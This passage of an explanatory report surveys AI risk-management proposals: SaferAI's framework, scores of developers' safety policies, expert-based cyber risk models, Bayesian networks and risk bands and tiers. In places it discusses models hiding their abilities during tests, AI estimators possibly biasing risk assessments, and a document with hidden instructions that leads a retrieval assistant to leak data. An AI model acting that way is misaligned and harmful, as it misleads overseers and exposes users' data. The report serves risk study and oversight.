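Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this before the final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the finished model. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, so a developer that waits for the test results may need security that is still a year away. Commercial pressure is also weaker before the run than near a release date.

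The developer can write its scenarios, set its limit and choose its pairs of thresholds without the finished model. It can also predict which KRI thresholds the model will cross by using scaling laws, which are statistical patterns that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. But it has to take measurements and search for unexpected dangers during development, because an AI model, unlike an aircraft, could conceivably cause harm while the company is still building it.

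During training, the developer repeats its tests at fixed intervals and whenever it has added a certain amount of computing power. It should use them to estimate an upper bound on what the model can do, and its testers must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. After release, the developer checks its usage records for real incidents, in case its scenarios were too optimistic.

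A prediction made before training may be wrong, and Campos and colleagues accept that scaling laws don't replace measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk modelling could become less useful if models routinely hide their abilities or if benchmarks no longer capture new abilities. If every new model scored close to 100% on Cybench, a company could not use a 60% threshold to decide which of them needed more protection.

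### Who is responsible

Campos and colleagues give each risk an owner, a senior manager who decides how to handle it. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the owners' decisions but must not make them, because nobody should check their own choices. A committee of the board oversees senior management, and internal auditors report to that committee instead of to the managers they examine. Outside auditors supply expertise that the company lacks.

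The company keeps a register that lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its paired thresholds and a plan of action. Staff need a way to report problems anonymously, since a junior engineer may notice a danger long before the board does. Campos and colleagues also want companies to tell the public about the risks they create and to report incidents to a regulator or an industry body.

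Almost all of this is ordinary practice in banks and large listed companies. It is probably the easiest part of the framework to adopt, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. However, unless an audit committee has a member who can judge whether a 20% estimate in a scenario should have been 60%, it can check only that the company followed its procedure.

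### A limit that the regulator enforces

Under the 2025 framework, a company can set its own limit and decide whether it has complied. That December, Touzet and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the framework, outlined a licensing option in which a regulator would instead compare independently audited results with a preset limit. Developers would have to account for how one failure makes another more likely and express the results as a probability and either an amount of economic damage or a number of people harmed.

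The regulator would make the final decision instead of the developer, which has the most to gain from a release. But the regulator would still rely on the developer's scenarios, so the scheme is only as good as the audit. Touzet and colleagues leave open who would choose the auditors' standards, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international body like the ones for aviation and nuclear power.

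SaferAI doesn't think an estimate is enough for the worst harms. It argues that some outcomes are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and for these it wants deterministic proof that the system is safe. It points out that each of the five industries it studied has some pass-or-fail requirement. Even bank regulators, who work mostly with probabilities, make banks show that they would survive a specified market crash or recession.

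The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Bank stress tests and reactor safety tests guarantee a minimum of resilience against chosen events. A bank that passes its test can still fail in a worse recession, and a reactor that withstands every accident on the official list still has some chance of a meltdown. No regulator in the five industries has reduced the probability of catastrophe to zero, so requiring this for AI would go well beyond what those regulators have achieved.

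Touzet and colleagues concede that developers couldn't supply the proof for current models, whose workings emerge from training rather than design. Nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a loss of control happens, and researchers don't know which observable signs would indicate how likely it is. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify, including the mathematical guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose and better methods for reading a model's internal workings.

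They add in passing that proof will probably become necessary at about the same level of ability at which risk estimates stop working. A model that can cause the gravest harms may also be able to hide its abilities during tests. If that is right, a regulator could lose its estimates before it has proof to replace them. It would then have to forbid the most capable models or accept a risk that nobody could quantify.

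### How developers' policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the 12 companies that had published safety policies after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul were from SaferAI's standard. These companies range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a policy.

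The researchers turned the 2025 framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the framework's four parts, and another scored the fourth, on company governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's policies.

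The part that covers risk limits and paired thresholds was the weakest. Scores ran from 5% to 28%, and even the best practices combined would have earned only 39%. The criteria closest to a numeric risk estimate produced these results:

| What the policy should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| A risk limit that combines probability and severity | Nobody above 10% |
| Numeric KRI thresholds | Eight of 12 companies at 10% or below |
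| Numeric targets for security against theft | Ten companies at 0%; Google DeepMind at 50% |
| Numeric targets for safeguards against misuse | Nobody above 10% |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk below the limit | Google DeepMind highest, at 50% |
| A commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50%, most others at 25% or below |

By SaferAI's definition, a risk threshold needs both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm a company would accept. Some companies had specified only the severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither company gave an acceptable probability, which anyone would need to check its decisions.

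Companies sometimes removed numbers when they revised their policies. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research by progress at, for example, twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. In the next version it referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues note that a company may have good reasons for such a change, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains them.

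These scores need careful interpretation, partly because SaferAI wrote the standard, graded the policies against it, and helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the policy that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. They also describe the criteria as aspirational and drawn from industries with decades of practice. A company that considers numeric limits premature scores close to zero on the criteria that require them, so the results partly measure disagreement with SaferAI.

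The researchers assessed only what companies promised in these policies, not what they did or how good their procedures were. Other rankings that include research and test reports give different results. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. The findings about missing numbers are more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can read a policy and check whether it contains a probability.

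The scores describe the policies of 2025. In a later revision of the paper, Stelling and colleagues mention version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, but they kept the score for version 2.2 because the new one appeared after their assessment closed. They note that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained at length why. The version in force since July would probably lose marks for dropping that commitment. It might gain some for its numeric thresholds on automated research, since OpenAI earned credit for a similar one, but it still sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

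## Can risk models turn test results into probabilities of harm?

SaferAI's framework works only if someone can estimate how much more likely a $500 million attack becomes when an AI model scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises. In December 2025, SaferAI researchers published a method for calculating this and applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack. The method turns test results into probabilities and expected losses, but it relies on the judgement of experts, or of AI systems imitating experts, to link the two. Nobody has yet checked the results against real attacks, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

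### Scenarios, steps and a baseline

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios to represent a type of risk.
2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose tests whose results bear on each part.
5. Ask experts how each part would change as AI models pass harder tests.
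6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyber attacks, the researchers take attackers from a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. Combining these levels with published lists of targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios. They discard the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, and mostly keep attacks that have been common. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but think new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

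In the second step, the researchers describe each scenario by four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then split the chance of success into the stages of the attack. Smaller stages are easier to match to a test, and defenders can use them to see where an attack is most likely to fail. But if the stages are too small, each expert may imagine a different way of completing them, and the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen. Experts who answer a broader question can also allow for routes that the researchers didn't think of.

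The baseline comes from incident reports, case studies and statistics on past attacks, and a specialist reviews each one. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers gave one of them 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified. He objected to all three, which suggests he was paying attention, but the researchers tested only one reviewer.

### The calculation with and without AI

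Suppose 20 criminal groups each try to extort money from companies 10 times a year. Each attempt has three stages, which succeed 20%, 50% and 50% of the time if the earlier stages have worked. The overall chance of success is therefore 5%, so about 10 of the year's 200 attempts succeed. If each successful attack costs the victim $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

The groups then start using an AI model that raises their chance of success at the first stage from 20% to 30%. The model also speeds up their work, helps them find richer victims and attracts a few new groups.

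| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 24 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 times |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $32.4 million | 3.24 times |

The expected loss more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than half, because the increases multiply. The marginal risk is $22.4 million a year. The higher chance of success accounts for less than half of the change, and an 80% rise in the number of attacks accounts for most of the rest.

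Some researchers measure the resources an attack requires instead of its probability. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who identified typical attacks from more than 12,000 real incidents, asked experts which stages use at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those stages require. This may be a simpler way to show where AI helps. But to compare the result with a risk threshold, a developer would still need to know how many more attacks the reduction would lead to.

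### How a test score becomes a probability

The best evidence for the "with AI" column would come from uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. These studies are expensive, and each one's results apply to a single model, so they soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that any developer can run cheaply. They choose benchmarks whose hardest tasks no AI model can yet solve.

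Researchers first rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that cover the range. For each one, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task and every easier one, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given stage of an attack. Each estimate becomes a point on a graph, and the researchers fill in the values between the points. When a developer releases a new model, it can find the hardest task the model solves and read the estimate from the graph.

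The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi technique. For each question, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them separately. A risk model with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 sets of answers from each expert, so it can take up to a month of part-time work.

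The graph makes the estimate easy to repeat but no more objective. No experiment has shown that an AI model able to solve a certain hacking puzzle raises a gang's chance of success from 20% to 30%. Some of the matches are also poor. Neither of the researchers' benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, although many attacks begin with deception. Real AI models also don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so the developer has to approximate.

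### Combining uncertain answers

Murray and colleagues turn each expert's range into a curve that shows which values the expert considers more and less likely. A computer draws one value at random from the curve for each factor, calculates the expected loss, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses, whereas multiplying the experts' best guesses would produce a single figure that hides how unsure they are.

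Suppose that the number of attempts per group and the loss per attack are the only uncertain "with AI" figures in the table, and that each is equally likely to be half the figure shown or one and a half times as large. The expected loss then has four equally likely values: $8.1 million, $24.3 million twice, and $72.9 million. The average is still $32.4 million, but three of the four values are below it, and one is below the $10 million expected without AI. A developer could honestly report both that it expected losses to triple and that there was a one in four chance they would not rise.

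Each run uses only one expert's answers. Someone who thinks AI is very useful for one stage of an attack probably thinks the same about the others, and combining answers from different people would lose this pattern.

### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, including ransomware attacks on small and large companies and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

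The paper uses two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench's tasks come from hacking competitions, and BountyBench's come from real software flaws found through programmes that pay people to report them. The paper compares two scenarios with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. In the first scenario, attackers have the best AI of October 2025, which could solve about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the second, they have an AI model that can reliably solve every task in both.

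The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to provide estimates, and nine accepted. These nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as each of five imaginary specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase. Expected losses were higher still with an AI model that could solve every task. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. If that is right, regulators can't estimate the risk by tracking just one of these factors, such as the number of attacks.

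The expected loss fell in the two exceptions, which were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but part of the fall probably came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty.

For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the researchers calculate the average of a curve as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose that without AI the ransom lies between $1 million and $19 million, with a best guess of $4 million. The average is $6 million. If a simulated expert says that AI would raise the best guess to $5 million, but gives a range of only $3 million to $7 million, the average falls to $5 million. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the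 baseline, which lowered the average even when the best guess rose.

### How far apart the experts were

Human and simulated experts estimated the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

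The human estimates were also very uncertain. The average increase was above the 75th percentile of the simulated results, so a minority of very large losses must have pulled it up. In nearly every scenario, the results became more spread out as the AI became more capable. Human experts disagreed most about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

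Even these wide ranges leave out how much losses would vary from one year to the next, because they describe only the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Murray and colleagues expect that the experts underestimated rare, very large losses, which are the focus of most proposals to limit catastrophic risk.

Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The researchers assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards completely and that defenders don't improve their own protection in response. Adding a factor for safeguards would be simple. If safeguards kept the model from three-quarters of the groups that wanted to use it, the added risk would fall by roughly three-quarters. The researchers left this factor out because determined attackers could still defeat most safeguards in 2025.

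The results are therefore more useful for showing where experts disagree than for measuring the risk. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects no change, they know what evidence to look for.

### Smaller studies and the risk of an epidemic

SaferAI researchers had already tried the central step on a smaller scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to link one benchmark, Cybench, to one factor in a risk model. They presented expert judgement as a necessary starting point and hoped uplift studies and better tests would gradually make risk models less dependent on it.

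In 2025, GovAI published an estimate by Luca Righetti for biological weapons. According to Murray and colleagues, he started from a hypothetical uplift study result instead of a benchmark score. He estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

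This starting point is closer to the harm than a benchmark score is, because it describes what people can do with an AI model's help. Modelers must still estimate, among other things, how many people would want to cause an epidemic and how many of their attempts would lead to one. The result also depends on the share of people who were capable to begin with. A rise from 1% to 11% would multiply the number of capable people by 11, while a rise from 40% to 50% would increase it by only a quarter.

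### Bayesian networks and thresholds

A developer or regulator may only need to know whether a threat has become serious enough to pause a release or order an audit, not the expected loss in dollars. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, addresses this decision.

They found that AI companies mostly define their cyber thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The company Magic is more specific, and its critical level includes an AI model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. This is still a capability threshold, not a risk threshold. In an earlier paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several of the same researchers deliberately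 set their thresholds low because they had no reliable risk estimates.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a threat crosses a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain and arrows show which points influence which others. Each point has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the points that influence it.

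Suppose a threshold is a certain yearly loss from phishing. Whether losses exceed it depends on how capable an AI model is and how good companies' defences are:

| AI model | Defences | Probability that losses exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | Weak | 60% |
| Highly capable | Strong | 20% |
| Less capable | Weak | 10% |
| Less capable | Strong | 2% |

Before testing the model, the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is highly capable and a 50% chance that defences are weak. The probability of crossing the threshold is then about 20%. If tests show that the model is highly capable, the probability rises to 40%. If the developer then learns that defences are strong, it falls back to 20%. A regulator that required an audit above 25% would require one after the tests and could drop the requirement once it had evidence that the defences were strong.

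Analysts can also use the network to reason from losses back to capability. If losses exceeded the threshold and nobody had yet tested the model, the probability that it was highly capable would rise from 40% to about 82%. Benchmark scores, expert opinions and reports of real attacks can therefore all contribute to the same estimate.

Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, so the two groups differ more in purpose than in technique. SaferAI's researchers follow one kind of attack from start to finish and estimate its yearly cost. To ask experts fewer questions, they make each stage depend only on the previous one and on the AI model's test results. They can use the network to calculate the attack's overall chance of success, but not every other probability, such as the chance that one stage worked given that a much later one did. Jackson and colleagues want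 to model risk more broadly, including defences. They use phishing as an example and don't propose a definitive threshold.

### When a network becomes too large

The phishing table needs four probabilities because the result has two influences, each with two possible values. With ten influences, it would need 1,024. If each of the ten could be low, medium or high, it would need 59,049. No panel of experts could provide that many estimates, so modellers have to leave out influences or assume a simple rule for how they combine.

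The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a loop, but companies improve their filters in response to better phishing, and criminals then change their methods. A modeller could draw a separate copy of the network for each month, with each month's filters depending on the previous month's phishing. A year would then require 12 linked copies, each with its own probabilities to estimate. Alternatively, the modeller could use a static network and replace it often.

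A larger network may be less accurate if the extra probabilities are guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other weaknesses of AI risk models. Many participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models. Members of both the SaferAI and Berkeley groups co-wrote the paper, so people who build these models largely accept the criticisms below.

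### Stages that succeed or fail together

Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, but an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too. Suppose an attack has four stages, and experts think AI is equally likely to raise the chance of success at each stage to 50% or leave it at 10%, for an average of 30%. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 0.8% of the time. If AI helps with either all four stages or none, the figure is about 3.1%, nearly four times as high.

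SaferAI's researchers partly address this problem by using one expert's answers for each run and linking every stage to an AI model's test results. But they treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although more criminals would presumably try an easier attack. Including this connection would raise the estimated risk from a more capable model.

A modeller can't simply add every connection between factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Someone would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related, usually without data, and those guesses could add more error than they remove.

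Test scores can also be too low, either because an AI model hides its abilities or because testers don't get its best performance. Every risk estimate based on those scores will then be too low as well. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other single factor. Running more simulations would not reveal the problem, because each one would start from the same wrong scores.

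### Missing scenarios

The workshop participants pointed out that many risk models give only a lower bound because they cover a fraction of the ways harm could occur. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most $1 billion a year in cyber losses, and the risk model covers nine attack scenarios. If losses from the nine scenarios add up to $700 million, the developer can't conclude that it has met the limit, since other kinds of attack might add more than $300 million. If losses from the nine add up to $1.2 billion, the AI model exceeds the limit whatever the other attacks would cost.

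That second conclusion holds only if the nine estimates are not too high. SaferAI's estimates may be too high because they leave out safeguards and improvements in defence. They are also a lower bound in another respect, so a regulator can't safely treat their total as either a minimum or a maximum.

Missing scenarios matter less for other decisions. A company choosing between two defences against ransomware needs to know which one prevents more damage, and an estimate that covers only ransomware may be good enough for that. Proving that a model is safe would require an upper bound on its risk, which is much harder to get.

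### No record to check against

An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and their absence provides little evidence about small probabilities. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one would be 99%. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100, the chance would still be about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 2, and Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets this kind of upper limit on the probability of an attack.

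Cyber attacks are common enough to test a risk model in principle. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more attacks of a certain type once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The researchers think the increase should be large enough for companies that track cyber crime to notice. If AI reached that level without such an increase, that would be evidence against the model.

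The comparison is difficult in practice because estimates of the damage vary between sources, and databases of software flaws don't usually record whether an attacker used AI. AI models and defences also change at the same time as losses. If ransomware losses doubled in a year when three new models came out, it would be hard to tell which of them, if any, was responsible.

The "without AI" column may also become harder to fill in. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers will have fewer recent attacks that they can be sure didn't involve it. They would then have to rely on older data or ask volunteers to attempt tasks without AI.

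### AI systems as experts

The workshop participants were divided on simulated experts, which Barrett and colleagues had already used to assess a safety case. Without them, SaferAI would have had to recruit human panels for eight more scenarios, and few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons.

The checks so far mostly show that the simulated experts are consistent. When Murray and colleagues gave them results from two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the two estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts also largely agreed with one of two groups of human experts, but the two groups disagreed with each other, so this agreement isn't strong evidence of accuracy.

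Jackson and colleagues also warn that the method is circular, because the AI systems that provide the estimates are built in much the same way as the ones being assessed. As the estimating systems become more capable, they may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. SaferAI's simulated experts predicted smaller increases than the human experts did, but this doesn't show that their answers were deliberately low, since cautious human experts gave similar ones. The gap does mean that a company could get a lower risk estimate by replacing its human panel with simulated experts, and a regulator would have no easy way to tell which panel was right.

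### What the remedies can show

Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several risk models that make different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. If one model predicts losses of $50 million a year and another predicts $500 million, their average is not very informative. But if both show that better email filters would prevent more damage than better backups, a company can buy the filters with some confidence. Where the models' results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible.

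Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they rely on the same benchmarks and experts. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted past weather best. AI researchers have no comparable record of predictions for catastrophes, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement or treat all the models equally.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers change one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. If tripling a factor barely changes the total, they needn't study it further. If a small change moves the estimate across a limit, a regulator shouldn't rely on the estimate to decide whether the risk is within that limit. In the ransomware example, doubling any of the four factors doubles the loss, so the most uncertain factor is the most important to study. Murray and colleagues found that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty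 in their nine scenarios, which suggests that research on any one of them would narrow the range only slightly.

This technique tests only the assumptions already in the risk model. It can't reveal a missing scenario, and a result that hardly changes may still be wrong.

Even if researchers can't check a whole risk model, they can check one part of it against an experiment. This partial validation comes closest to a real test. For example, they could predict how much an AI model will help novices with one stage of an attack, publish the prediction, and then run an uplift study to check it. SaferAI plans to make such predictions.

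Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the risk model predicts that AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. With 100 people working with AI and 100 without, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points. Even if the study found the predicted increase, it could not rule out that AI made no difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 people in each group.

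Uplift studies also can't cover every part of a risk model. Researchers can recruit novices, but they can't run a realistic trial of a state's intelligence agency attacking another state. They can't test an AI model that doesn't exist yet either, although one reason SaferAI uses benchmarks is to estimate the risk from future models. Even if a trial confirmed every stage of an attack, it would not show how many people would attempt it.

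The workshop participants also wanted modellers to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise their estimates when an assumption fails. A much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack could require a revision. SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI, for example, describe the models of October 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

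## Could bands or tiers replace exact probabilities?

When experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, a result such as "1 in 333" looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Three papers propose coarser alternatives. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place each risk in one of nine likelihood bands. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) would sort AI systems into a few categories of expected harm, each with its own safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Berkeley researchers, sets limits for eight kinds of harm, mostly in words. Bands make it easier to sort many risks, but they are hard to add up, and a decision close to a limit still needs a finer estimate.

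### Searching for hazards

Wisakanto and her co-authors, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, start from the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use. An engineer can begin with a list of pumps and valves. An AI model has no such parts list, so assessors go through the system's characteristics instead, in four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as cybersecurity or biology;
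- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings let it do, such as use the internet;
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that it could harm.

For each characteristic, assessors imagine it at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm from an AI system doing something well that nobody wanted, or doing a wanted task badly. The two can occur together, as when a system skilfully carries out a plan whose side effects it has failed to understand. Assessors also consider combinations of characteristics, because strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of hacking and privileged access to a network could together allow an attack that any two of them would not.

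Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI's researchers instead studied nine cyber attacks closely and left out the rest. A broad search should miss fewer scenarios, but it can't guarantee a complete list. Wisakanto and colleagues' method includes examples of individual hazards, and assessors have to add the ones that apply to their own system.

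Assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. In one example, a company's AI assistant answers questions by searching a store of documents. An attacker adds a document with hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can work forwards from an ability, as in this example, or backwards from a harm to the events that would have to come first.

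They also cover how a harm might spread. If a diagnostic model makes small errors that disadvantage one group of patients, the damage grows as more doctors use it, and grows further if other hospitals adopt similar models.

### From a pathway to a band

The method has six severity levels and nine likelihood levels. Assessors judge severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, by deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other effects. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 over the period of the assessment, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. The other seven cover the range from 1 in 10 to 1 in a trillion, which is eleven factors of ten, so at least some of them must span more than one factor of ten.

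To find the right likelihood level, assessors break the pathway into steps. Wisakanto and her co-authors give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has the skills to plan an attack on a power grid. If it does, they think there is a 20% chance that somebody uses it for this within a year, and a 3% chance that such an attempt causes a blackout. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.003, or about 1 in 333. The scenario would fall in a band that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

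The 3% has to cover everything attackers do in the year. If ten groups misuse the model and each has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one blackout is about 26%. That raises the result to about 1 in 38, which belongs in a higher band. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for repeated opportunities and for steps that make each other more likely. The simplified formula also doesn't subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without AI, so it gives the scenario's total risk, not its marginal risk.

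### The report card

A standard table converts each of the 54 combinations of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The workbook, a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the method, then produces a report card. The card shows the highest risk level of any scenario for each group of characteristics, and the highest level overall. A chart sorts the results by type of social damage, such as infrastructure failure or the breakdown of government.

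The card comes with two other documents. One counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and the other records the assessors' evidence, assumptions and reasoning. This record may be more valuable than the card. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online essay, makes a similar point about early nuclear estimates, which reviewers attacked but which let them criticise specific data and assumptions for the first time. Bands keep most of this benefit, because a reviewer who thinks the 20% chance of misuse should be 60% can say so whether the final answer is a band or a number.

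There is little evidence yet of how well the method works. Specialists from high-risk industries who reviewed it liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty, but they also wanted exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgement before they begin. This feedback suggests that people find the method usable, but not that its estimates are accurate. The workbook was still an early version in "initial user testing" when the paper came out in April 2025. A useful next test would be to have two teams assess the same model separately and compare the bands they choose.

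### Tiers and their safeguards

Tiers go further than bands because they attach a required response to each level of risk. Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards a developer must apply. Their memo came out of an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They suggest tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", but leave the numbers that separate them to public debate and further research.

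A developer would first place a system in a tier before training, based on a forecast of its abilities. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft, would have to start then. The developer would reassess the tier during and after training, and after release if something important changed. For example, a model could move up a tier if somebody found a new way around its safeguards, even if its abilities were the same.

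Caputo and his co-authors describe two ways to attach safeguards. In the first, the developer has a risk budget and chooses the safeguards itself. Suppose a model's expected harm is $30 million a year and the limit for its intended tier is $20 million. The developer could buy a filter that reduces the harm by 40% for $3 million, or use four techniques that each cost $500,000 and remove 10% of the remaining harm. Either option would bring the harm below $20 million, so the developer would probably choose the four techniques and save $1 million. But if all four block the same requests, the harm falls only to $27 million, which is still over the limit.

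In the second approach, a regulator requires particular safeguards for each tier, whatever they cost. This is less flexible, but it may be better while nobody can measure reliably how much a safeguard reduces risk. A regulator could also combine the two approaches by requiring strong security against theft and letting developers choose how to prevent misuse.

The argument for sharing tiers between companies is that the public bears the combined risk from all of them. At present, nobody can compare OpenAI's "High" with Meta's, let alone estimate the total risk. Shared tiers would also let an auditor see which company's safeguards work best. The memo acknowledges that letting each company define its own tiers has encouraged experimentation, and that adopting a standard too early could discourage it.

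Shared names would not be enough, though. The memo recommends numeric tiers where the evidence allows, and cybersecurity is its main candidate because small attacks are common and companies already report them. For harms that nobody can quantify, it recommends tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario at the top and partial versions below. If neither approach works, developers would base the tiers on capabilities. "Dangerous" might then mean a certain expected loss for cyber attacks and a partly completed scenario for loss of control. A paper on risk analysis from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, objects that qualitative methods don't allow a rational comparison of risks and often mix facts with the decision-maker's preferences. The word "unacceptable" mixes the two, which is a good reason to publish the estimate and the tier separately.

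### The Berkeley thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes most of its thresholds in words. It adds numbers to a few, mainly in its worked examples and notes.

| Harm | Threshold, in brief | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals | 25 percentage points of added success or accuracy, or half the gap between a non-expert and an expert |
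| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive the people testing it | It can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time |
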